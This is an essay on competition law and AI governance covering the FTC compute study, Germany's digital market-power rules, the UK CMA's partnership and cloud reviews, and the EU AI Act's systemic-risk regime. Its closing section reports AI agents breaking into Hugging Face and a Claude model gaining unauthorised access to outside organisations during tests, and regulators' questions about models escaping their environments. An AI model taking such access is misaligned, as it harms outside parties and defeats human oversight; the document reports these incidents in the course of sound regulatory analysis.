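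The evidence is stronger for targeted measures than for a general break-up. Enforcers could review hiring deals as mergers and forbid long exclusive contracts while preserving the benefits of joint chip design. A break-up would make more sense if cloud companies began to refuse compute to independent labs or charge them more than their own AI teams. The published parts of the FTC study do not show that they have done either.

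### Whether a few owners are safer

Some people who worry about AI safety see an advantage in compute concentration. The standard statement of their case is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, which a government can detect, count and withhold, while software and data are easy to copy and hide. Only a few companies make the chips, so regulators have few places to inspect. The paper's proposals include a registry of advanced chips, but it also warns that such controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

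The United States had already begun to use compute in this way. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report very large training runs and the location of very large computing clusters. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Narechania and Sitaraman briefly suggest going further, either by making cloud providers liable for harmful uses so that they screen their customers, or by requiring every user to have a licence. They concede that licences could also keep newcomers out.

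A regulator could reach 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by dealing with five American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers use, although Epoch AI has no power to inspect them. But Epoch AI also finds that the top labs do not yet use most AI compute, so much of the capacity lies outside the companies that safety rules usually target. Compute is also a less reliable sign of danger when developers learn to do more with less. Sitaraman notes in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched or exceeded the performance of American rivals with a fraction of their resources.

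The same concentration gives the owners power over the state. A government that relies on five companies to watch AI development, and runs its own services on their clouds, will find it hard to punish them. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* lists the capture of public infrastructure among the dangers of concentrated AI. Screening by cloud companies would also have them supervise their competitors. Google would check the training runs of labs that compete with Google DeepMind. It would learn more about their plans, and the FTC study already found cloud companies' access to such information troubling.

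Separation would remove that conflict of interest without making the regulator's job harder. If Amazon had to sell its AI business, there would still be one Amazon cloud to inspect. Narechania and Sitaraman do not propose dividing that cloud into competing companies, which would require more inspections. However, separation would leave the owners nearly as rich and as necessary to the government as before. Direct inspection by public officials would help by making the government less dependent on what the owners chose to report.

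### Compute and the three schools

American policy so far is closest to the Chicago school's expectation that the state will not act against owners of compute without proof of harm. The FTC study began under a neo-Brandeisian chair, but it led to neither separation nor a duty to serve all labs equally, and the inquiries since then examine particular deals and practices. Nobody has created the independent authority that an ordoliberal would want to supervise suppliers that labs cannot avoid. But officials might have acted the same way without any influence from Chicago ideas. The administration wants American companies to build data centres faster than China, which is a reason to leave the builders alone. Ferguson's interest in hiring deals fits Republican distrust of big technology companies better than Chicago economics. Several inquiries are also less than a year old, which may explain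 why they have not led to action, and a lawsuit over Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would weaken the Chicago reading.

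## Germany's rules on digital market power and their reach over AI

Germany comes closer than the United States to having the independent supervisor of powerful suppliers that an ordoliberal would want. Since January 2021, section 19a of the GWB has let the Bundeskartellamt restrain large digital companies even in markets they do not yet dominate. The section applies to all of a company's services, so it could cover cloud services and AI models. The office has used it in cases about maps, virtual-reality headsets and online shopping, but has not yet brought a case about AI or cloud services.

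### How section 19a works

The Bundeskartellamt first decides whether a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". It considers the company's financial strength, its data and how far other businesses depend on it. This finding lasts five years and does not itself prohibit any conduct. The office can then open a separate case and prohibit conduct from a list in the act, such as favouring the company's own products over rivals' or making it hard for customers to take their data elsewhere. The company can defend the conduct, but it bears the burden of proving a good reason for it.

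Suppose Google let its own AI assistant read what is on an Android phone's screen but denied other assistants that access. The Bundeskartellamt could rely on its existing finding about Google to examine the refusal, without proving that Google dominated a market for assistants. The European Commission is already examining conduct of this kind under the Digital Markets Act.

The German government's *Bericht gemäß § 19a Absatz 4 des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026), a review of Section 19a's first years, lists five designated companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon and Apple appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice, which hears these appeals directly, upheld both designations in less than two years. An earlier case about Facebook's use of personal data took eight years and seven months under the ordinary rules.

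Section 19a covers four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, all but Oracle. Among the labs, it covers Google DeepMind and Meta but not OpenAI, Anthropic or SpaceXAI. It does not cover Nvidia either. The Bundeskartellamt could therefore forbid Microsoft to favour its own AI on its cloud more easily than it could make Nvidia sell chips to every lab on the same terms.

The rules have had modest results so far. Since April 2025, Google has had to license its maps, app store and voice assistant to carmakers separately rather than as a bundle. In 2026 the office ordered Amazon to stop controlling the prices of independent sellers and to give up €59 million in gains. In the case closest to AI, Google promised to give users more control over how it combines their personal data across services. Such data can also help train models.

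Cases that reached a decision on conduct took two years and two months on average. That is quick for competition law, but long enough for a lab to replace its models several times. The Digital Markets Act binds a company only in the services that the European Commission has named, so the government expects the section's flexibility to be an advantage with AI, though this is still a prediction.

### Remedies without wrongdoing

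Section 32f, which parliament added in 2023, lets the Bundeskartellamt impose remedies after a sector inquiry if it finds a significant and continuing disruption of competition, even on companies that have broken no rules. As a last resort, it can make a dominant or designated company sell part of its business. Section 32f is the German power best suited to a chip supplier like Nvidia, but the office does not appear to have opened a sector inquiry into AI chips or cloud computing.

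The office first tried to use the section in a case on wholesale fuel that it opened in March 2025, according to *Major Developments in German Competition Law in the First Half of* (2026), a survey by the law firm SZA. It demanded information from two companies that publish fuel prices, but in April 2026 a court in Düsseldorf suspended the demands, doubting that the office could issue them at all in such a case. The court's doubts extended to the new version of the section, which Parliament had tightened in late March because of high fuel prices and which took effect on 1 April. The office has paused the case until the Federal Court of Justice clarifies the law.

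The industry association Bitkom, which represents digital companies, wants parliament to delete section 32f without replacement (*Befugnisse des Bundeskartellamts nach Sektoruntersuchungen*, 2026). Küsters and Oakes argued for such powers two years before the section existed, saying that structural remedies and clear prohibitions would restrain digital companies better than a narrow test of price and efficiency.

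The Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse objects to the whole approach, arguing that technology leaders lose their positions to better ideas, that the race for the best AI model is wide open, and that rules on lobbying and campaign finance are better protection against the political power of rich companies. But one of its examples of a leader that lost its position is Skype, which Microsoft bought and later closed in favour of its own product, Teams. Skype's closure did not end Microsoft's power.

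### Why Microsoft and OpenAI escaped merger control

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was the first large AI deal that the Bundeskartellamt examined, and the office published the result in November 2023. German merger control can cover a minority investment because it requires only "material competitive influence" over another company, whereas EU law requires control. A deal must also exceed certain thresholds. OpenAI had too little turnover in Germany to meet the usual ones, so the office turned to one based on the deal's value, which applies above €400 million if the target has substantial activities in Germany.

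The reasoning in the Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control* depends on the order of events:

| Date | Step | Did Microsoft gain new influence? | Was OpenAI substantially active in Germany? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion investment | Probably | No |
| 2021 | Closer partnership | Yes, if not already in 2019 | No |
| 2023 | Investment of several billion dollars | No | Yes |

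Microsoft never had to notify the partnership because no single step met both conditions for notification. It gained its influence over OpenAI when OpenAI had hardly any business in Germany, and by the time OpenAI had enough business there, the office could not establish that Microsoft's influence had grown.

The Bundeskartellamt said it would look again if Microsoft's influence increased. It added that the two companies remained legally independent, so the rules on agreements still applied to their cooperation. Its president, Andreas Mundt, said AI could stimulate competition but could also strengthen the large internet companies, and that the office needed to watch their involvement in young AI companies closely.

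A year later, the office reached a similar result on Microsoft's hiring of staff from the startup Inflection. MLex's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI hires escape German merger review* (2024) reports that Inflection's activities in Germany were too minor for a review. But the office concluded that taking over all of a company's employees, together with its intellectual property and financing agreements, can count as a merger. Similar hiring deals could therefore face review, at least if the startup already has German customers.

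### Would the proposed reform have caught the deal?

The government's draft amendment of August 2026 is meant to close this gap. The *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (Bundesregierung, 2026) would extend the value threshold to targets that are not yet active in Germany but very probably will be, normally within two years.

The two-year test would probably still have missed Microsoft's investments in OpenAI. Two years after the 2019 investment, OpenAI still had no substantial German business. Two years after the 2021 investment would have been late enough, but officials would have had to predict OpenAI's success with high probability a year before ChatGPT appeared. The Bundeskartellamt wanted a different test, based on a deal's impact in Germany rather than the target's activity there. That test might have worked better, since Microsoft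 could use OpenAI's technology in products it already sold to Germans, but the government did not adopt it.

The draft also raises the turnover thresholds, so the office would review fewer ordinary mergers. SZA reports that the office had warned that this could create a gap in its control of economic power.

### What Germany's advisers recommend

The most detailed German advice on competition in AI comes from the Kommission Wettbewerb & Künstliche Intelligenz, a temporary panel that the economics ministry appointed. Its report, *KI, Wettbewerb & Wettbewerbsfähigkeit* (April 2026), made 20 recommendations. The panel had fifteen members, including executives from Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Siemens, and one of its three chairs was the competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun.

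It asked the government to support enforcement of section 19a and the Digital Markets Act, and to push for the act to cover AI applications and the largest clouds. A commentary by Podszun and colleagues, which did not bind the other members, suggests that chatbots such as ChatGPT could count as "virtual assistants", a category already in the act. That could bring OpenAI under duties that section 19a does not currently impose on it. In November 2025, the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should come under the act.

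The panel also wanted closer control of partnerships, minority stakes and hiring deals. It did not ask for a power to call in any deal the authority found worrying because, according to Podszun's commentary, this would create uncertainty for companies. The commentary goes further and argues that the authorities must stop companies that already control digital infrastructure from expanding by acquisition, which would be stricter than the usual case-by-case test.

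The Monopolies Commission (Monopolkommission) is a permanent body that reports every two years. Its 2024 report covered digital ecosystems, for which it proposed an economic test, and access to data. In July 2025 it urged the EU to keep competition as its "guiding principle" for digital infrastructure, according to MLex's *Digital Networks Act must not jeopardize competition, German advisory body says* (2025). That advice concerned telecoms networks, but the same reasoning would count against protecting a few European cloud companies from competition.

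### Support for European computing power

German industrial policy fits less easily with ordoliberal ideas. The expert panel wants federal, state and local governments to pool their demand and become "anchor customers" of European AI infrastructure. It proposes a sovereign wealth fund of about €300 billion for 2026 to 2035, open to private investors and aimed at strategic technologies in general. It also proposes reserving at least 10 per cent of defence spending for AI and other disruptive technologies, or about €15 billion a year once the defence budget reaches €152 billion in 2029.

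Podszun defends the anchor-customer plan as a market-friendly alternative to subsidies, because the state would only redirect money it already spends. This is true if European suppliers are as good and as cheap as American ones, but otherwise the extra cost is a hidden subsidy. Eucken wanted the state to set rules without choosing winners, and preferring suppliers by location comes close to choosing them. Aware of this danger, the panel rejected permanent support and warned that public money could displace private investment.

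Some of its members would gain from the plan. Ferri Abolhassan of Deutsche Telekom called for the state to act as an anchor customer and noted that his company had already built an AI data centre for industry. Another chair, Rolf Schumann, helps run Schwarz Digits, which sells cloud services. Podszun acknowledged the overlapping interests but saw nothing improper or hidden in them. heise's *Commission Competition and AI* reports that a group of companies around Google has already filed a complaint against the award of a contract for a secure government cloud.

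The commentary also defends pooling European companies' efforts in cloud and AI, on the grounds that none of them could enter the market alone. The Bundeskartellamt accepts this reasoning in other industries. In the first half of 2026 it cleared a joint venture between Rheinmetall and OHB for military satellite communications because their skills were complementary. An ordoliberal could accept a joint project that brings a new competitor into the market, provided the state still allowed smaller European companies to compete with it.

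Even a successful European cloud would still depend on Nvidia, which makes the 10,000 chips in Deutsche Telekom's data centre. The panel therefore recommended diversifying chip suppliers, and advised Germany against joining the costly race to build ever larger models.

### Easing the AI Act

The panel wanted the government to firmly enforce rules that open markets, such as competition law, and to simplify rules with other aims, such as data protection and the AI Act. It asked for longer transition periods and separate treatment of business customers under the AI Act, and for a moratorium on new EU digital laws. The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, called the recommendations a mandate for the government to act and wrote that prosperity grows where the state does not regulate every development in advance.

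Axel Metzger, a law professor on the panel, defended the moratorium by arguing that small companies and startups can hardly cope with the amount of EU legislation. The ordoliberal Eucken would have sympathised, since rules that only large companies can afford help close a market to newcomers. But the argument does not apply to the AI Act's duties for developers of the largest models, because few small companies will ever have to meet them. Podszun and colleagues were also cautious about deregulation, writing that simply calling for it ignores the complexity of modern societies. Amodei has asked for mandatory tests and audits of frontier models, though his company would bear the cost.

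### Silence on AI safety

None of the panel's 20 recommendations concerns the safety of frontier models. The introduction lists subjects the panel left out, including jobs, consumer law and the effects on democracy, but not catastrophic accidents. The Bundeskartellamt's statements about Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection deal only with market power, and the office does not appear to have published a view on safety coordination between labs.

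The Bundeskartellamt's job is to protect competition, not to judge how dangerous a model is. Germany has no frontier lab, so any pacing agreement would mainly involve American companies, and the European Commission would be more likely than the Bundeskartellamt to examine it.

The panel wants to open AI markets to more developers but has not considered whether more developers would race each other. It also wants to simplify the AI Act, which would weaken the law that competition authorities can leave safety to.

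Under section 32c of the GWB, companies with a substantial legal and economic interest in working with competitors can require the Bundeskartellamt to decide, normally within six months, whether it sees any reason to act. They have no such right to apply for the EU's public-interest decisions. A favourable decision from the Bundeskartellamt would not bind courts or the European Commission. The procedure would suit a plan by two AI labs to test each other's unreleased models, but the office could hardly issue a favourable decision for a joint slowdown.

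### Germany and the three schools

Sections 19a and 32f support the ordoliberal expectation of an independent authority that keeps markets open, more clearly than anything in American policy does. The evidence is weaker for AI, where Germany has not used its powers, and state support for European infrastructure departs from the ordoliberal tradition. Party politics explains little, because governments led by Christian Democrats and by Social Democrats have both added to these powers. Industrial policy is a more serious alternative explanation, since all five designated companies are American and the panel's aims included technological sovereignty, but the fact that the first Section 32f case concerned fuel counts against it. A German inquiry into a European cloud company that had grown powerful through public contracts would better test whether the rules apply to everyone.

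## The UK reviews of AI partnerships and foundation models

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Before deciding that case, it studied the whole market for foundation models and reviewed four similar deals. It has done more work on competition in AI than the Bundeskartellamt, but neither has forbidden anything yet.

### What the CMA feared from foundation models

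The study began in May 2023 in response to a government white paper. According to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), ministers had asked regulators to apply five principles to AI, the first being "safety, security and robustness". The CMA's review covered competition and consumer protection. According to Silicon UK's *UK’s Foundation Model Review Warns Of AI Risks*, it left out security and online safety.

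The CMA's report that September proposed seven principles, which Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick* (2023) lists as accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Most of them concern market structure. For example, access means that developers can obtain data and compute without unnecessary restrictions, and diversity means that both open and closed models remain available. Accountability and transparency come closest to safety. Accountability means that developers and the companies that deploy their models are responsible for the output consumers receive, and transparency means that customers know the models' risks and limitations. Burness Paull's *CMA proposes new competition and consumer principles for AI foundation models* adds that the CMA wanted safeguards to protect people from "bad actors" using the models.

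These principles carry no penalties. They would suit a case in which a chatbot gives a customer false advice about a loan, because the customer, the product and the company responsible are all easy to identify. But they offer little to someone harmed by a model they have never used.

By April 2024 the CMA was more worried. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," its chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said in a CMA press release. The update that month reduced the principles to six by folding flexibility into choice. It also named three risks, which Bristows' *CMA's potential competition concerns for Foundation Models/Generative AI* summarises:

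- Companies that control critical inputs, such as compute, may withhold them to protect themselves from competition.
- Powerful companies may use their position in other markets, such as office software, to distort the choice of AI services.
- Partnerships between the main companies may strengthen the market power they already have.

The CMA had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It planned to use merger control against the third risk. Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA publishes update on its initial review into AI foundation models* (2024) explains that the CMA saw new digital powers, then still before parliament, as the way to address the second.

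The CMA's update, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), also argued that diversity improves resilience by avoiding over-dependence on a handful of companies, which matters because finance, health care and defence may all come to use these models. If every British hospital relied on one model, a single fault could affect all of them at once. This is a good safety reason for having several developers. But the CMA also wanted "sharp-edged competition" between the largest companies, and did not consider whether such competition could make them careless.

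### Five partnerships and the test of material influence

British merger control covers more than full takeovers. *Open and shut*, a commentary by the law firm Macfarlanes, describes three levels of control. The highest is legal control, normally a majority of the votes. The next is de facto control, where an investor decides the company's policy in practice. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to affect that policy significantly, for example through a minority stake, a board seat or a commercial relationship the company cannot do without. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

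The deal must also be large enough. During most of these reviews, either the target needed more than £70 million in UK turnover or the deal had to create or increase a share of at least 25 per cent in some category of goods or services.

| Partnership | Decision | New influence or control? | Outcome and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No | No merger; Microsoft's €15 million investment would give it less than 1 per cent of the shares |
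| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Yes | Cleared; Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Outside the CMA's powers; the deal met neither size test |
| Alphabet and Anthropic | November 2024 | No | No merger; Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | No | No merger; Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not moved beyond it |

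Inflection was the only case the CMA treated as a merger. Microsoft, already an investor in the startup, hired nearly all its staff and licensed its technology without acquiring the company. The CMA held that a team with its know-how can be a business under merger law, and the Bundeskartellamt reached the same conclusion two months later. An American company that hires a rival's engineers to avoid notifying US regulators can therefore still face a CMA review, though the CMA has to show that competition would suffer.

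The OpenAI review took the longest. The CMA asked for comments in December 2023, opened its formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and closed it the next day, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023). By then Microsoft had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which weakened the argument that Microsoft controlled the lab. The CMA wrote in its decision that it had taken recent developments into account.

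By 2023 the CMA could not review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, because British law normally gives it four months from the time a completed deal becomes public. It needed a later change of control. The German case failed for almost the same reason. A cloud company that invests while a lab is small and then increases its stake without taking control can escape merger review by both authorities.

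Joel Bamford, who runs the CMA's merger work, stressed the limits of the Microsoft-OpenAI decision. National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* quotes the authority as saying that the decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise". This caveat applies to four of the five cases, in which the CMA did not get as far as assessing harm. The FTC's study of three of these partnerships made no finding of harm either.

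Parliament has since closed part of the gap. Since January 2025 the CMA can also review a deal in which one party has at least a third of a British market and more than £350 million in British turnover, even if the target sells very little. Amazon receives up to 40 per cent of British cloud spending, so the same investment in Anthropic might now qualify. The CMA would still have to show material influence, and the government said in March 2025 that it would consult on making that test clearer for business.

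### Growth, a new chair and strategic market status

In January 2025 ministers replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. They wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In May they issued a "strategic steer", a statement of priorities that the CMA must take into account but need not obey in individual cases. In it, they asked the CMA to use its digital powers independently, flexibly and proportionately to support growth.

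The CMA had closed four of the five reviews before Bokkerink left, so the steer cannot explain most of the merger results. The steer's effect is clearer in how the CMA now works. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* (2026) describes an authority turning from "ball-breaker to deal-maker" and increasingly accepting companies' promises where it could have imposed rules.

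The CMA could impose rules under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity. The company must have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, a position of strategic significance, and turnover of more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. An investigation normally takes up to nine months, and a designation lasts five years.

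Designation allows the CMA to write conduct requirements for a company, such as a duty to deal fairly with rivals, but prohibits nothing by itself. The finding that starts the process under Germany's section 19a works the same way in that it prohibits nothing by itself. The CMA can fine a designated company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking its conduct requirements. Unlike the EU's Digital Markets Act, the British law has no standard list of duties for every designated company.

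The CMA made its first three designations in October 2025, for Google's search services and for Google's and Apple's mobile platforms. The search designation includes Google's AI-generated answers but leaves out its Gemini assistant, which the CMA promised to keep under review. No designation yet covers the supply of frontier models, cloud computing or chips.

### Where the cloud review stands

In July 2025, two months after the final growth steer, a CMA inquiry group found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services. The investigation had begun in October 2023. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023) records the group's recommendation that the CMA give priority to investigating both companies for strategic market status.

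The CMA's board instead put off the cloud investigations and accepted voluntary steps, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (31 March 2026). Gurr took no part in the decision. Amazon and Microsoft agreed that British customers switching provider would not be charged "egress fees", the fees for moving data out of a cloud, for at least 180 days. Customers who use several clouds would pay no more than cost for moving data. Both companies also promised to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

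The board had seen no comparable progress on Microsoft's software licences. The inquiry group had found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google far more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. The CMA therefore opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software on 14 May, and on 16 October it proposed a designation. It wants to examine the licences and whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Microsoft's Copilot. According to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), the deadline for a final decision is 13 February 2027.

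Also on 16 October, the CMA reported on the cloud promises. Stanciuc's *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (2026) reports that both companies had connected their data centres to rivals', starting with Google, and had dropped the switching fees. The CMA wants them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move applications between them. A call for evidence on both closed on 3 December, and the next progress report is due in spring 2027. Microsoft welcomed what it took to be a finding that its cloud position does not warrant designation, but Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA is keeping a full investigation under review.

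Critics think the CMA has given up too much. The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group, says that Amazon and Microsoft control 70 to 80 per cent of the British cloud market and that three and a half years have passed since the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, began to study it. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) also asks whether the authority is under-using its powers. The promises produced results within six months, probably sooner than an investigation followed by conduct requirements would have. But the possibility of a formal investigation gives companies a reason to cooperate, and that reason may weaken the longer the CMA goes without opening one.

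Cheaper switching between cloud providers brings only small gains for frontier AI. It helps a retailer that wants to run its website on two clouds, but it doesn't create spare capacity for a lab that needs a very large cluster of chips.

### Safety belongs to a separate institute

The government gave frontier safety to another body, the AI Safety Institute, which it set up in November 2023 inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Labs give it access voluntarily. In late 2024, for example, the institute and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

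The institute is not a regulator, so it cannot license a model, delay a release or fine a lab that refuses access. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but it does not appear to have introduced a bill. British competition officials, unlike their counterparts in Brussels, therefore cannot point to a statute that already deals with the danger.

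The arrangement suits competition law because each lab deals separately with a public body, so rivals don't need to make agreements with each other. That protection would disappear if officials passed one lab's release plans to another, because competitors can also collude through an intermediary.

The government does not appear to have taken a public position on pacing agreements or an antitrust waiver, and the CMA has not published guidance on safety coordination between labs. The nearest thing to an official view dates from the May 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether to stop. Britain has thus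 encouraged labs to be ready to pause individually, which raises few competition problems.

The CMA would probably leave that question to ministers. In its March paper on cloud services, the board wrote that industrial and security policy involves trade-offs that are "clearly for government to make".

### How far the environmental guidance would stretch

The nearest British precedent for cooperation in the public interest is the CMA's Green Agreements Guidance of October 2023. British law sets the same four conditions for an exception as Article 101(3), including that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. For most environmental agreements, the CMA counts only benefits to people who buy the products concerned, but for agreements that combat climate change it counts benefits to all British consumers. It justified the difference by the scale of the threat and Britain's binding climate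 commitments.

The difference could decide an AI case. In the hypothetical Article 101 example, the joint delay failed when only the labs' customers counted. With similar figures for Britain, it would pass under the climate rule.

The guidance does not cover AI safety, and it excludes agreements with wider social aims. The reasoning behind the climate rule applies only partly to AI. Like climate change, a catastrophic AI accident would harm people far beyond a company's customers, and no company can prevent it alone. But officials can measure emissions in tonnes and compare them with a legal target for 2050. Parliament has set no target for the speed of AI development, and nobody can yet say how much a three-month delay would reduce the risk.

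The other conditions would still apply. As under Article 101, shared tests for dangerous capabilities could meet them far more easily than a pacing agreement among all the leading labs.

The CMA wrote the climate rule without new legislation, so it could write a similar one for AI. It also promised not to fine companies that discuss a green agreement with it in advance and hear no objection. Labs would value the same promise. But such guidance would not bind the courts, and customers could still sue.

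Ministers have a stronger power under the Competition Act 1998, which lets the Secretary of State exempt agreements from the British ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The government did so in March 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate supplies during the pandemic. Britain therefore has the kind of waiver that Amodei wanted and that the EU cannot grant. A British waiver alone would achieve little, because the exempted agreement could still be challenged under American and European law.

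### The UK and the three schools

The new digital regime resembles the ordoliberal model, since an authority can set duties for powerful companies without first proving an abuse. The CMA's use of it is closer to the Chicago school, which fears mistaken intervention. An ordoliberal would object both to negotiating rules company by company and to a government replacing a regulator's chair to change its priorities. The merger reviews are weak evidence for any school, because most ended on questions of jurisdiction. Industrial policy explains the cloud decision at least as well as Chicago ideas do. The board cited the growth steer among its reasons, and a country that has accepted it cannot "own the AI stack" has a motive to stay on good terms with the American companies that do. The decision on Microsoft's software in February 2027, and any duties that follow, will show whether the CMA is willing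 to impose rules when negotiation fails.

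## The EU AI Act's rules for the largest models

Britain tests frontier models by arrangement with the labs, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires labs to test their own. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems built for particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, and its strictest duties apply only to models that may pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the largest ones.

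### How the Act singles out a model

The European Commission's current text of *Article 51* says that a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls this an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and chips improve. The Commission can amend the threshold, but it is still 10^25.

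An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip in 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second at peak, and a real training run might achieve 40 per cent of that.

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours

Ten thousand of these chips would reach the threshold in 29 days. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $14 million, which is small for a leading lab but large for a startup.

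The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can argue in the same notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Guidelines from July 2025 require the provider to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A developer could therefore argue that a large model performs far below the frontier, but would probably fail if it argued that good safeguards make a powerful model harmless.

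The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to these rules, after considering the criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. These include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider whose model is designated can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

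### Duties, code of practice and fines

| Provider | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any general-purpose model | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content |
| Model with systemic risk | All of these, plus adversarial testing, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, reports of serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, and cybersecurity for the model and the hardware that holds it |

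The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that providers must address, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are close to Amodei's concerns, though the Act does not limit how fast a lab may develop its models.

A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a lab sets its own risk limits, reports on them to the AI Office, and promises to continue developing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. As with the Seoul commitments, each lab makes this promise separately, so the promise is unlikely to breach Article 101 of the EU Treaty.

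Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). SpaceXAI accepted only the safety chapter. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access, including to its source code, and require a provider to reduce a risk. In the worst case, it can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission then makes binding. Christoph compares this procedure to the one in EU competition law. A separate regulation on evaluations and fine proceedings has applied since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations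 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million maximum applies, so it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate. For Alphabet, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Competition law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover, so a lab that secretly agreed with its rivals to slow down would risk a fine more than three times as large as a lab that neglected a systemic risk.

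### What the 2026 simplification law changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the recitals of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the burden of compliance had proved "heavier than expected", partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The law delayed the rules for those systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The law also extended relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

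The duties for models with systemic risk did not change, as Constantin noted in September. Neither did the threshold or the procedure for contesting it. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the law also clarified the AI Office's authority over systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as a lab's chatbot. The AI Office therefore kept its powers over frontier labs, while manufacturers gained time.

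### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

By October the AI Office was asking about particular accidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews article. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told the Act's panel of independent scientists that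 the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. The panel held a special meeting that day on loss of control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

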